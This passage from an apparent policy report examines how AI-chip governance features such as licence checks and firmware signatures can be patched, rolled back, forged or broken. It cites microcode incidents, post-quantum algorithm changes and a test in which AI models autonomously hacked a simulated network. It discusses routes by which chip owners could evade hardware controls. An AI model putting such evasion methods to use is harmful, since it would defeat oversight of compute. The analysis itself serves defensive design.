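256 × 23 × 6 ≈ 35,000 transistors

The largest single LMS tree can sign only 2^25 times, or about 34 million. Petrie's system could need 23,000 licences per second, which would use up the tree in 24 minutes. Linked trees allow more signatures but make each one longer. The issuer would also have to keep a perfect record of the one-time keys it had used, and restoring an old backup could make it use one twice. Petrie recommends keeping several backups of the issuing keys in different places, which makes this mistake more likely. A manufacturer that signs a few dozen firmware releases can keep this record much more easily.

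### US guidance on signing firmware

The National Security Agency (NSA) first published CNSA 2.0, its list of approved algorithms for US national security systems, in 2022. For firmware, the list recommends LMS and XMSS, a similar hash-based scheme, and also permits ML-DSA. The NSA wanted vendors to prefer these algorithms by 2025 and to use them exclusively for firmware by 2030. More broadly, new equipment for national security systems must generally comply with CNSA 2.0 by 1 January 2027 (Otto 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*).

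Civilian agencies follow NIST. NIST's October 2026 report, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026), includes code signing among the uses that have to move to new algorithms. *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines* (Coker, 2026) gives 2031 as the deadline for federal agencies. That deadline may change, because NIST announced on 3 December that it would soon publish a faster timetable for retiring the older algorithms.

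These rules do not bind commercial AI data centres, but they are a reasonable guide for chip designers. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a feature that a manufacturer starts designing now would reach all leading AI chips between late 2027 and late 2030. If the feature's boot ROM accepted only elliptic-curve signatures, some of those chips would go on sale just as the NSA stopped allowing such signatures on firmware.

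In December 2026 the NSA also advised operators to use at least RSA-3072 or P-384 for root keys when they update their systems. (RSA is an older algorithm that relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers.) In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) considers both options to be stopgaps until ML-DSA is available. Engineers can later replace a stopgap in software, but one in mask ROM remains for the life of the chip.

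### What AI systems found in 2026

In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that weakened HAWK, a lattice-based signature scheme that NIST was considering as a standard. According to The Hacker News (2026), an AI model developed and verified the attack in about 60 hours. The estimated work to break the smallest version fell from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of 67 million. For HAWK-512, the estimate fell from 2^150 to 2^108, which is still impractical. No product depended on HAWK, so nobody had to replace anything. A chip maker that had already put HAWK in mask ROM would have permanently lost much of its safety margin.

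On 30 November Anthropic released four papers on lattices. One describes a new quantum attack, and the other three support the security of lattice-based systems (Martin, 2026, *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*). The attack applies to module lattices, the kind used in ML-DSA and the encryption standard ML-KEM. Its running time grows roughly as *n*^(log *n*), where *n* is the size of each component of the lattice and the number of components is fixed. Cryptographers had expected it to grow much faster.

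The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of cryptographers, examined the attack before publication. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concludes that the attack does not compromise either standard. Both standards keep *n* at 256 and add components for greater security, so the slower growth has little effect on them. Even against their smallest versions, the attack would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations, which is much more computation than older attacks need. Anthropic found no improvement in attacks by ordinary computers or in any attacks on unstructured lattices.

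CIRG expects researchers to improve the attack soon, but does not know whether this will reduce the computation needed to break the standards. It also mentions separate, slightly faster attacks on structured lattices that run on ordinary computers and use OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Some cryptographers already distrusted the structure. In June, a post on the cr.yp.to blog (2026) argued that no expert would now rely on ideal lattices, a closely related type, for security.

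NIST (2026) responded on 3 December that it remained confident in its post-quantum standards and that organisations should "aggressively accelerate" their move to them. Soghoian (2026) points out in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that this confidence seems to concern only the published papers.

AI companies had also told the US government about other findings, which remain unpublished. On 2 December three US agencies described them as "recent discoveries that impact the security of some cryptographic systems currently in use" and said they posed no immediate and widespread threat (quoted in Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The agencies did not name an algorithm. Valsorda infers that curves of about 256 bits are probably broken or much weaker than expected, because the NSA told operators to look for elliptic curves other than P-384 and P-521 but did not list RSA. The security expert Bruce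 Schneier says a reliable source told him that P-256 was broken. He also thinks the break almost certainly does not expose systems in operation (Petersson, 2026, *Are Your Hardware Keys Still Safe?*).

Google then announced that from 15 March 2027 its Chrome browser would reject website certificates issued under P-256 authority keys. Chrome will still accept P-256 keys that belong to individual websites, so Hurst concludes that the attack is probably expensive. This evidence is all indirect, and Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, has warned against reading too much into the government's advice.

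| Algorithm | Position on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| HAWK | Significantly weakened by a published attack; larger versions still impractical to break |
| ML-DSA and ML-KEM | Not broken; the new quantum attack costs more than older ones |
| P-256 and similar curves | Probably weakened; no published attack or official confirmation |
| P-384 and RSA-3072 | No known break by ordinary computers; the NSA accepts them for now |
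| LMS, XMSS and SLH-DSA | No attack among the published findings |

Petrie's main design uses an elliptic-curve algorithm but does not specify the curve. If a manufacturer had already built millions of chips to this design using P-256, regulators would now have to decide whether to trust them without knowing what resources the attack requires. His advice to choose "well-validated algorithms" would not have ruled out P-256, which engineers have used for more than two decades.

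Chrome gave the web about 15 weeks to change. Hurst explains that a deadline this short is possible because browser makers decide which authorities to accept, certificates expire within 200 days, and browsers already support other algorithms. A key in mask ROM never expires, and the chip may not support another algorithm. According to Garrett, most TPMs more than a couple of years old support only RSA-2048 and P-256. Their owners can switch to RSA, although it signs more slowly. If their TPMs supported only P-256, they would have to replace the hardware.

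### Requiring two signatures

A boot ROM can check two signatures made with different algorithms and accept firmware only if both are valid, so a forger has to break both algorithms. If the ROM accepts either signature, the forger needs to break only the weaker algorithm. This is why Valsorda warns that authentication stays insecure until the last vulnerable root key is gone.

Requiring both makes it more likely that genuine updates will fail, since losing either private key blocks them. As an illustration, suppose that each algorithm has a 5% chance of being broken during the chip's life and a 1% chance of becoming unusable through a lost key or a faulty check. If these events are independent:

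| What the boot ROM requires | Forged updates pass | Genuine updates fail |
|---|---|---|
| One algorithm | 5% | 1% |
| Either of two | 9.75% | 0.01% |
| Both of two | 0.25% | 1.99% |
| Any two of three | 0.73% | 0.03% |

Requiring two valid signatures out of three gives the best balance in this example, but it adds a third verification routine that nobody can correct. The algorithms may also fail together. A large quantum computer would break both RSA and elliptic-curve signatures, so the algorithms should rely on different mathematical problems, as CIRG recommends.

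Version 2 of Caliptra, the open-source security block, combines P-384 with either ML-DSA-87 or LMS. With ML-DSA-87, the two signatures total 4,723 bytes (96 + 4,627). Pairing an elliptic curve with LMS protects mainly against faulty code and reused one-time keys, because a badly broken hash function could defeat both signatures.

Requiring two signatures suits a governance feature mainly because it works without the owner's cooperation. If one algorithm is broken, the other still blocks forged firmware, even on a chip whose owner never installs an update. The manufacturer can also still send repairs that the chip can verify.

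### Spare keys in fuses

Chips can also hold several keys and revoke them one by one. Storing a separate 384-bit hash for each of four keys would take 1,536 fuses. Caliptra instead hashes the whole list of keys, which takes 384 fuses for the hash and four to revoke individual keys, or 388 in total.

Spare keys help if someone steals or loses a private key, but if all the keys use the same algorithm, breaking that algorithm defeats them all. To guard against this, at least one key has to use a different algorithm, and the boot ROM must already contain the code to check its signatures. A designer could leave a slot blank for a future key, but the chip would have to use an existing algorithm to check that whoever fills it is authorized. Anyone able to forge signatures under that algorithm could permanently install their own key.

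Retiring a weak key also requires someone to burn a fuse in every chip. Apple or Google might be able to do this through automatic updates to phones. But an AI chip owner who can now forge licences would probably refuse the update, so regulators would need inspections or some other way to compel it.

### Security blocks with different mathematics

Petrie's mix of security blocks works like requiring several signatures. If a tenth of a chip's blocks used a broken algorithm, the chip's owner could satisfy those blocks with forged licences, but the rest would still stop the chip. He suggests using several public-key algorithms, some resistant to quantum computers, and two types of block that don't use public-key cryptography.

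One type of block uses AES-256, a standard cipher, with a secret 256-bit key that the block and the issuer share. Known quantum attacks threaten AES much less than they threaten elliptic curves. Anthropic's July results included a new attack on AES, but only on versions with fewer rounds of scrambling than the standard requires. Petrie estimates that tens of thousands of these blocks would occupy less than 1% of a modern AI chip.

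The drawback is having to manage secrets, which Petrie's main design avoids. If each of a million chips had 1,000 AES blocks, the issuer would have to protect a billion keys, or 32 gigabytes, and use them every time it issued licences. Anyone who copied the database could unlock every block.

The block without cryptography gets weaker with use, because each licence shows the owner 50 of its 10,000 secret bits. Petrie allows for about 100 licences over five years, which would expose at most 5,000 bits. An owner who knew half the bits would have to guess about 25 of the 50 in a forged licence:

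2^25 ≈ 34 million guesses

If the block enforced a one-second delay per guess, the guessing would take about a year. This estimate is for a single block, and a chip would contain many, each with its own secret.

A hundred of these blocks would need a million antifuse bits per chip, compared with the tens or hundreds of spare fuses that Petrie expects on current chips. They would also limit how often an owner could restart the chip. Monthly licences would use 60 of the 100 over five years, and every restart would require another, leaving only 40 restarts before the block becomes weaker than Petrie intended.

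## Repairing processors after sale

The code that checks signatures has to stay fixed, but manufacturers can repair much of the rest of a processor after selling it. Intel has supported microcode patches since the Pentium Pro of 1995, and AMD since 1999. *Reverse Engineering x86 Processor Microcode* (Koppe, Kollenda and colleagues, 2019) suggests that the Pentium's division bug encouraged manufacturers to develop patchable microcode.

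### How a microcode patch works

Intel and AMD processors for PCs and servers carry out each program instruction as one or more smaller internal steps. For common instructions, such as addition, fixed circuits produce these steps directly. Rarer and more complicated instructions use microcode, which lists their steps in a read-only memory. Koppe and colleagues worked out how AMD processors released between 2003 and 2013 patch this code:

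1. AMD writes replacement steps and puts them in an update file, along with the ROM addresses where they should take over.
2. Each time the computer starts, its BIOS or operating system passes the file to the processor.
3. The processor checks the file. These AMD chips verified only a checksum, whereas Intel has signed its patches since 1995 and AMD adopted strong cryptographic protection in 2011.
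4. The processor copies the replacement steps into a small writable patch memory and the addresses into match registers, of which the update file has room for eight.
5. When the processor reaches one of those addresses, the match register diverts it to the patch memory.
6. The replacement steps might, for example, correct an unusual input and then jump back to the original code in ROM.

The patch memory loses its contents when the processor resets, so the computer has to load the patch again each time it starts. Intel's *Microcode Update Guidance* recommends loading the patch before the processor runs the first BIOS instruction, because some repairs work only if they load early enough. Intel's patches are generally cumulative, so the latest one also contains the earlier repairs for that model.

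With eight match registers, a patch can intercept the ROM at only eight places, and long replacements may not fit in the patch memory. A patch also cannot divert an instruction that fixed circuits handle without microcode, so it could not correct an addition circuit that gave wrong answers. And a patch cannot repair a broken patch mechanism, a problem AMD had with the K7, its first processor to support updates.

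AI accelerators have several small processors that run firmware. An NVIDIA server with eight GPUs has a management controller for the GPU board and another for the whole server, and each GPU has its own start-up firmware. A firmware update can replace a whole program instead of diverting a few steps, as a microcode patch does. The new program normally stays in flash memory when the power goes off. Firmware is therefore a better place for a governance rule, since a rule in a patch would disappear at the next restart unless something forced the computer to load it again. Like a patch, new firmware cannot change the chip's circuits.

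### The Spectre patch that Intel withdrew

In January 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre, a group of flaws in how processors guess which instructions will come next and start running them early. This can leave traces that reveal one program's data to another. Intel's microcode update added a control that the affected chips did not have when they were sold, which operating systems could use to restrict the guessing.

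Intel released the update on 8 January. By 11 January it had acknowledged that some computers with its Haswell and Broadwell processors were restarting unexpectedly. PC Perspective's *Intel Responds to Reboot Issues With Meltdown and Spectre Updates* (2018) reproduced a bulletin of 17 January that added four more processor generations to those affected. On 22 January, according to SecureWorld, Intel told computer makers, cloud companies and users to stop installing the update because of the restarts and "other unpredictable system behavior".

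Intel had already advised suppliers to return to the previous year's microcode (Nestor, *Intel Identifies Cause of Reboot Issue*, 2018). This avoided the restarts but also removed the new protection against Spectre. Intel had found the cause of the restarts on Haswell and Broadwell by 22 January, but users still had to wait for computer makers to test the corrected version (MCPmag, *Intel Roots Out Cause of Reboot Problems After Meltdown Patch*, 2018).

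Intel's customers could recover quickly because the old microcode still loaded. Strict rollback protection would have blocked it. If the January update had raised a minimum version in the fuses, Intel would have had to reissue the old code under a higher version number, with the original flaw still in it. A manufacturer can avoid this problem by raising the minimum only after the new version has run on many machines. For a licence check, however, the delay would give owners time to reinstall the flawed version and keep using it.

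### Fixes that slow the processor

Downfall, a flaw that a researcher disclosed in August 2023, also let one program read data belonging to another. It involved Gather, an instruction that collects data from scattered places in memory, and affected Intel processors from the Skylake to the Rocket Lake generations. Intel fixed it in microcode at a considerable cost in speed for some programs. Larabel (2023), in *Initial Benchmarks Of The Intel Downfall Mitigation Performance Impact*, published the first measurements a day after the disclosure. The largest loss in these tests was 39%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel's Downfall Mitigations Drop Performance Up to 39%, Tests Show*. A program that loses 39% of its speed takes

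1 / (1 − 0.39) ≈ 1.64

times as long to finish. Intel and the researcher put the possible overhead even higher, at up to 50%.

Ubuntu, which distributes a version of Linux, expected the fix to have minimal effects on most benchmarks because they rarely use Gather. It expected larger effects on some data-centre and machine-learning software.

Repairs to AI chips can also reduce performance. AMD's *GPU Memory Leaks* describes a new operating mode that protects programs sharing a GPU from one another. AMD expects the mode to slow systems that would otherwise run several programs at once, by an amount that depends on the number of programs.

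Intel let owners decline the Downfall fix. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *GDS*, the microcode added one setting that turns the protection off and another that locks it on. If fixing a governance feature slowed the chip, the owner would have one more reason to refuse the fix. With a 39% loss of speed, a data centre with 10,000 chips would do the work of 6,100. A regulator would therefore want the chip's protected start-up code to set the lock before any of the owner's software runs.

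### Damage that an update cannot reverse

In 2024 Intel investigated repeated crashes in its 13th and 14th generation desktop processors. Hannaford's *Intel Core 13th and 14th Gen Desktop Instability Root Cause Update* traces the crashes to a circuit that distributes the processor's clock signal. High voltage and temperature made this circuit age too quickly. Some of the excess voltage came from motherboard settings, but the processor's own microcode was also requesting too much.

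Intel corrected the microcode in stages:

| Update | Date | What it changed |
|---|---|---|
| 0x125 | June 2024 | Stopped i9 processors from staying in higher performance states when they were too hot |
| 0x129 | August 2024 | Limited voltage requests above 1.55 volts |
| 0x12B | September 2024 | Reduced voltage requests when the processor was idle or doing light work |
| 0x12F | Later | Further reduced the risk after reports from systems that had run for days with light work |

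In Intel's tests of the last two updates, any change in speed fell within the normal variation between runs. But the updates could only prevent further wear. Intel described the August update as a preventative measure for processors without symptoms, and TechRadar's *Intel admits damage to unstable 14th-gen and 13th-gen CPUs is permanent* reported that processors already crashing would keep crashing. Intel extended its warranty but planned no recall.

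Owners also had to wait for their motherboard's maker to release the fix. Intel distributed the August update through new BIOS versions, not through operating systems, and said in September that testing and releasing the next update might take several weeks. Meanwhile, unpatched processors could continue to wear.

Faulty governance firmware could also do lasting damage. Petrie's firmware licence check records used licences by burning spare fuses, and a chip might have only 100 of them. If a programming error burned one fuse at every restart, 100 restarts would use them all up. The manufacturer could correct the error, but the chip would have nowhere left to record a new licence. If a flaw exposed a device's private signing key, an update could close the leak, but anyone who already had a copy of the key could still forge that device's meter readings. Designers should therefore put separate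 limits on irreversible actions, such as a circuit that allows only one licence fuse to be burned a day.

### Switching off a faulty feature

Manufacturers sometimes use an update to disable a feature they cannot repair satisfactorily. Intel's TSX instructions let several parts of a program work on shared data at the same time, and the processor discards the changes if they conflict. In 2014 Intel turned TSX off in its Haswell processors and some Broadwell ones after an erratum was found, according to Vumetric's *Intel sticks another nail in the coffin of TSX* (2021).

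Later processors had a different TSX fault, which affected the order of memory operations. Intel seems to have known about it since June 2018, according to *Intel Disables TSX for More CPUs via Microcode Updates* (Tom's Hardware). In October 2018 an update disabled one of the two ways of using TSX and restricted the other. Almost three years later, Intel disabled TSX by default on many processors from the Skylake to Coffee Lake generations.

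Owners lost a useful function. According to Intel figures quoted in Slashdot's *Intel To Disable TSX By Default On More CPUs With New Microcode* (2021), TSX improved performance about 40% in specific workloads and four to five times in some database benchmarks. But programs still worked, because Intel had always required them to include a fallback for failed TSX operations.

A governance feature could have a fallback too. If a chip had two independent ways of counting computation and one proved faulty, the manufacturer could switch it off and leave the other running.

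Intel (2021) warned that the 2018 update could also cause one performance counter on the affected processors to contain unexpected values. It advised developers of measurement tools to avoid that counter, which left them with three general-purpose counters instead of four in a typical configuration. The 2021 update made the fourth reliable again. Ansari's cheapest design for a compute meter reuses existing performance counters in AI chips. A repair to an unrelated function could make such a meter inaccurate without changing the metering code, so the manufacturer would need to retest the meter after every update to the chip.

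### How often accelerator firmware needs repair

Between 29 August 2024 and 10 July 2025, NVIDIA published 33 security bulletins, about one every ten days. Most concerned drivers and other software on the host computer. One covered its Delegated License System, software that issues licences for some NVIDIA products. A licensing scheme for AI chips would need similar software, which would also need repairs.

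Fewer bulletins concern firmware, but such flaws have appeared regularly in both NVIDIA's and AMD's products:

- In March 2025 NVIDIA fixed flaws in the management controller of its eight-GPU Hopper boards and in the GPUs' start-up firmware, according to heise's *Various attacks on Nvidia's Hopper AI architecture conceivable*.
- In August 2025 AMD (2025) disclosed a flaw in its power-management firmware that involved inadequate checking of inputs. Another bulletin, in May 2026, included a further flaw in power-management firmware.
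- In September 2025 NVIDIA's *Security Bulletin* (2025) announced another update for the management controllers in its data-centre systems.
- In February 2026 AMD (2026) disclosed that it had left debugging code active in its video-decoding firmware.
- In May 2026 Cybersecurity Help's *Hardware Internal or Debug Modes Allow Override of Locks* (2026) listed a flaw in a microcontroller for NVIDIA's B300 systems, for which a patch was available.
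- In August 2026 INCIBE's *CVE-2026-47626* (2026) listed a memory error in the system firmware of the DGX Spark, NVIDIA's desktop AI computer. An earlier update for the same computer had fixed fourteen flaws, several of them in firmware.

The bulletins show that both leading suppliers keep finding mistakes in this kind of code after selling the chips. The number of bulletins is a poor measure of quality, since a company that searches harder for flaws will publish more bulletins. A licence check in firmware would probably need repairs after sale too, although a small, separate program should need fewer than a complete management controller.

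Manufacturers do not always provide a repair. CIRCL's *CVE-2024-21950* (2026) describes a flaw in remote-management firmware that could let a privileged attacker read a limited area of memory. For AMD's MI300X and MI300A accelerators, the entry reads "No fix planned".

"Privileged" means the attacker already has extensive control of the machine. To exploit the March 2025 flaw in NVIDIA's management controller, for example, an attacker first needed administrative access to the server's other controller. Companies reasonably treat such flaws as less urgent, but under a licensing scheme the administrator may work for the chip's owner. Regulators would need their own severity ratings and an agreement with the manufacturer to fix flaws that ordinary customers could ignore.

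### How quickly operators install fixes

Manufacturers publish the dates of their fixes, but there seem to be no public statistics on how quickly data-centre operators install them. The available evidence is about the obstacles to installation.

Some products get fixes later than others. AMD began releasing protections against its GPU memory leak in May 2024, but the firmware update it lists for one accelerator, the MI210, dates from June 2025. For another flaw, in its Linux GPU driver, AMD had a fix for most products in July 2026. It published its advisory in September and planned the fixes for embedded processors for October, according to Arghire in *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday*. Customers with those processors therefore had to wait for a fix after the flaw was public.

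Operators may postpone installing an update to avoid interrupting work. According to *The Linux Microcode Loader*, part of the Linux kernel documentation, changing microcode on a running computer is risky because a new patch may remove a function that a program is still using, causing an error when the program next tries to use it. Restarting first is safer but takes the machine out of service. An operator training a large model could stop at a saved checkpoint, but might prefer to wait until the run finishes.

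Others may doubt that they need the fix. In *NVIDIA GPU Display Driver Security Bulletin (CVE-2026-24187)*, a post on NVIDIA's developer forum, a company asked whether it had to patch a financial customer's GPU servers, because they had no outside connection. The company had no NVIDIA support licence, and Dell, which made the servers, had referred it to NVIDIA. This is a single case, but a regulator would want governance features repaired even on isolated servers.

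Delays add up when repairs are frequent. Suppose a manufacturer fixes a governance feature twice a year and an operator installs each fix 90 days after its release. The chips then spend

2 × 90 = 180 days

of each year, about half the time, running a flaw that the manufacturer has already fixed and perhaps described in public. If the operator installed each fix within 14 days, the total would fall to 28 days, or about 8% of the year. A regulator could only count on the shorter delay if it could make updates compulsory.

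### What has to work before a patch can help

To accept a repair, a chip must be able to start, read the update from storage, verify the signature and write the new code to memory that its processor can use. These functions depend on fixed circuits and boot code. A fault in any of them may block the repair that would have corrected it, as happened with AMD's K7.

The benefit of patching therefore depends on how much of a feature lies outside this fixed part. As an illustration, suppose that a firmware licence check has an average of two serious undiscovered faults when it goes on sale, that faults occur independently, and that 5% of them fall in the fixed part. The average number of permanent faults is then 0.1, and the chance of at least one is

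1 − *e*^−0.1 ≈ 10%

If the same design were entirely fixed, the chance would be

1 − *e*^−2 ≈ 86%

A simpler hardwired design might do much better. If it had a tenth as many faults as the firmware version, or 0.2 on average, its chance of a permanent fault would be about 18%. These numbers are invented, but they show why patching helps complicated features most. A very small circuit, such as one of Petrie's security blocks, may be almost as reliable without patching. The firmware version would also have about 1.9 repairable faults on average, and an owner might exploit each one until it was fixed.

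Designers can make more faults repairable by leaving spare patch memory and by letting signed firmware override the result of a hardwired check that turns out to be wrong. Overriding checks this way gives up some of the protection of hardwiring. Before shipping each batch, the manufacturer could install a harmless trial update on a sample of chips. A fault in the update path would then show up while the manufacturer could still correct the masks.

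## How the update channel can fail

Any route for repairing a chip can also carry changes that nobody responsible for it wanted. This is the usual objection to updatable governance features: they add attack surface, meaning more places where an attacker can try to get in. The objection covers four different failures:

- the chip accepts an update that no authorised signer approved;
- it accepts a genuine but outdated release with a known flaw;
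- an authorised signer approves a harmful release, or a thief signs one with a stolen key;
- a well-meant update breaks chips that were working.

Better chip design can block forged and outdated updates. It does much less to prevent honest mistakes or harmful releases with valid signatures, because both depend on how the manufacturer writes, tests and signs its firmware.

### AMD's faulty signature check

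In September 2024 Google researchers told AMD that its processors could accept microcode patches that AMD had not signed. *AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability* (Solar Designer, 2025) quotes their explanation that the processors reduced each patch to a short value before checking the signature, but did this with a message authentication code when they should have used a hash function. A message authentication code lets two parties with a shared secret key check that nobody has altered their messages. Someone who knows the key can construct two files with the same short value.

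Every processor had to contain the key to check patches, so extracting it from one chip would have exposed all the others that used it. The researchers found that AMD had used the same key from Zen 1 until at least Zen 4, and that it was an example key printed in a NIST publication.

The flaw, known as EntrySign, affected processors from Zen 1, which went on sale in 2017, to Zen 5. An attacker needed administrator access to the machine to exploit it. AMD had received no reports of real attacks by June 2025, according to MiTAC's *AMD CPU Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability* (2025).

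| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2024 | Google reported the flaw to AMD |
| December 2024 | AMD gave computer makers the first fixes |
| January 2025 | A computer maker's website mentioned the fix before AMD had announced the flaw |
| February 2025 | AMD and Google announced the flaw but withheld the details |
| March 2025 | Google published the details |
| April 2025 | AMD added Zen 5 to the list of affected processors |

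AMD located the mistake in the ROM code that loads patches, and it could not rewrite that code in chips already sold. Its fix is itself a microcode patch, which replaces the faulty check with one that uses a secure hash function. A second update, to a separate security processor, ensures that the new check is in place before the main processor cores can try to load anything else. But the chip loses the patch at every reset, so it always starts with the faulty check and has to replace it again. On AMD's two oldest affected server generations, the fix also stops the operating system from loading microcode, so later patches can only be delivered through BIOS updates.

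The case supports the objection, since a processor that accepted no patches could not have accepted a forged one. However, the faulty part was permanent code, and AMD could repair it only because that code could load its own replacement. Petrie's hardwired security blocks accept no firmware, but they check signatures on licences. The same mistake in those blocks would let owners forge licences for as long as the chips lasted.

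### Old releases that still load

Installing a repaired release does not by itself raise the minimum version that rollback protection enforces. Suppose that release 5 has a security flaw and release 6 repairs it, but release 6 then turns out to crash some chips:

| Minimum version in the chip | Effect on the security flaw | Effect on the crashes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | The owner can reinstall release 5 and exploit the flaw | The owner can return to release 5 and keep working |
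| 6 | Release 5 no longer loads | The owner has to wait for release 7 |

The chip cannot distinguish a rollback meant to avoid a crash from one meant to avoid a rule, so no setting of the counter can allow the first and block the second. Petrie warns that one flawed release could remain usable indefinitely on chips last updated before that release. A chip that has been in storage for two years, for example, still has its old minimum firmware version. NVIDIA's mistaken RTX 3060 driver likewise remained usable on cards already sold.

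Manufacturers can reduce the conflict by raising the security version only for releases that repair a security flaw, so that owners can still roll back other updates. This does not help when the security repair is itself faulty, as Intel's first Spectre patch was. The conflict is strongest in that case, because the owner needs to return to an earlier version that the regulator wants to block.

AMD's repair also created a risk of unintended rollback. Its new patches use a different signature format, which a machine with an old BIOS cannot verify. Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (2026) warns that if an older Linux kernel tries to load such a patch, the processor may end up with the microcode stored in its BIOS, which could be years out of date. AMD therefore arranged for newer kernels to recognise these machines and load the last compatible release, from October 2025. The machines cannot use later releases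 until their owners install a new BIOS, which the computer maker has to supply.

In April 2026, more than 18 months after Google's report, Ubuntu was still adapting its earlier releases to the change. An update to the update mechanism can therefore split chips of the same model into two groups that need different files. A regulator would have to track both groups, and owners who disliked a new rule could prefer to stay in the older group.

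### Stolen keys and signed mistakes

A valid signature proves only that someone used the right key. In February 2022 a hacking group called Lapsus$ broke into NVIDIA's network and later published some of what it had stolen, including two certificates, with their private keys, that NVIDIA had used to sign Windows software. Both certificates had expired, but Windows still accepted some drivers signed with them, and other people soon used them to sign malicious programs. The group also demanded that NVIDIA remove its mining limiter.

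The group is not publicly known to have obtained the keys for NVIDIA's chip firmware. Those keys should be easier to protect, because a company that signs a few dozen firmware releases a year can keep the key on a device with no network connection. But the theft shows that people who object to a restriction may target the signing company instead of the chip.

Keeping the signing key offline does not stop a company from signing a harmful release itself. An employee might add a backdoor on purpose, or an attacker might alter the code on a developer's computer before it reaches the signing device. A company can also sign and publish such a release by accident, as NVIDIA did with its 2021 driver. Petrie and Aarne propose requiring approval from several organisations, so that one thief or one careless company could not issue a harmful release alone. The organisations could still all approve a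 release with a flaw that none of them noticed.

To recover from the theft of a key, the manufacturer has to revoke it on every chip. If someone misuses a key without copying it, the manufacturer can keep the key but has to raise the minimum firmware version above the harmful release. Both steps need the chip owner's cooperation.

### Updates that break working systems

On 11 November 2026 an outage interrupted Microsoft's email, Teams and Copilot services worldwide. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, report that Microsoft partly blamed a failure during a server upgrade, which it traced to a "latent defect" in a network fix it had begun installing over the summer. Six days later, an internal network at the National Security Agency went down. The US director of national intelligence said some systems had not "come back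 up" after the agency patched flaws in PHP, a programming language many websites use.

Microsoft's fix had been in use for months before it contributed to the outage. Manufacturers usually try an update on a few machines first, which works best for faults that are common and appear quickly. If a fault affects one chip in 10,000, the chance that a trial on 1,000 chips includes at least one faulty chip is only:

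1 − 0.9999^1000 ≈ 9.5%

A small trial of a firmware update would probably miss a defect that makes about 100 chips in a million fail. A trial of any size will miss a latent defect if the event that triggers it comes after the trial ends. By the time the defect appears, the manufacturer may also have raised the minimum firmware version, which would prevent a return to the earlier firmware.

A failure to restart is more serious for a chip than for an office network, because technicians can reinstall a server's software, but a chip that cannot start may be unable to receive the repair. One common defence is to store two copies of the firmware and start from the older one if the new one fails. This works only if the minimum allowed version is not raised until the new copy has started successfully. Another defence is to put recovery code in ROM, although the Apple and Nintendo Switch flaws were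 in such code.

Compulsory updates would make a faulty release more damaging. When owners choose when to update, those who wait still have working chips after a bad release. If a regulator required a new licence check on every AI chip within a few days, and the update wrongly rejected valid licences, all the chips could stop working at about the same time. Updating a small share of each owner's chips first would limit the damage, but would also give evaders longer to use the old version on the rest.

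### When AI finds the flaws

On 1 December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published the results of its hardest hacking test so far. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Two OpenAI models broke into it without human help. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the median times and costs:

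| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the network. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen in its earlier tests. However, conditions favoured the attacker. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that the models' safeguards were off, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start.

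The test involved a company network, not chip firmware, so it is most relevant to the companies that write and sign updates. An attacker who can break into a well-defended network for a few hundred dollars might reach the computers where engineers prepare firmware, even if the signing key is offline. Manufacturers would need to check that the file they sign matches code that reviewers have examined on separate machines.

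The evidence about flaws in code is more direct. Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 vulnerabilities in November 2026, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026). The Linux kernel project patched more than a thousand in a single month, according to Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026). Experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks. Of about 100,000 vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026, attackers are known to have exploited 1,363, or 1.4%.

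These figures strengthen the case for repairable features. AI can search for flaws in permanent code as easily as in updatable code, and owners of AI chips will have access to capable models. If an owner finds a way around a hardwired licence check, the manufacturer can fix the flaw only by replacing the chip.

But faster discovery also puts more strain on the update channel. Grantham-Philips and colleagues cite a Google report that attackers use AI to work backwards from a patch to the flaw it repairs. Each repair therefore helps attackers target chips that have not yet installed it. If a manufacturer had to repair a governance feature ten times a year instead of twice, and operators took 14 days to install each repair, chips would run with a published flaw for up to

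10 × 14 = 140 days

a year, compared with 28 days for two repairs. Operators could shorten this by installing updates sooner, but that leaves less time for testing. Yuval Itzchakov, a security executive quoted by The Straits Times, said that emergency patches often go into core systems within hours and without full testing. Suppose that each release has a 1% chance of seriously disrupting working chips. Two releases a year give a yearly risk of about 2%, and ten give

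1 − 0.99^10 ≈ 9.6%

Experts disagree about whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. Justin Cappos, a professor at New York University, thinks it is better at exploiting bugs than at fixing them. Anne Neuberger, a former White House cybersecurity official, considers it a more "valuable friend" to defenders. For chips, much depends on who searches the code for bugs first. A manufacturer can run the best available models on its boot code before making the masks, and this search can be most thorough if the code is short and rarely changes. The manufacturer has to search a large update system again with every release, and the chips' owners can search it too.

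Petrie and Aarne note that the security logic on the small processors inside NVIDIA's GPUs already appears to be formally verified, so formal verification seems practical for short programs. Reviewers would also need to examine the choice of algorithms and keys, where AMD made a mistake that went unreported for seven years.

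## Who may change the rules, and how chips are made to follow

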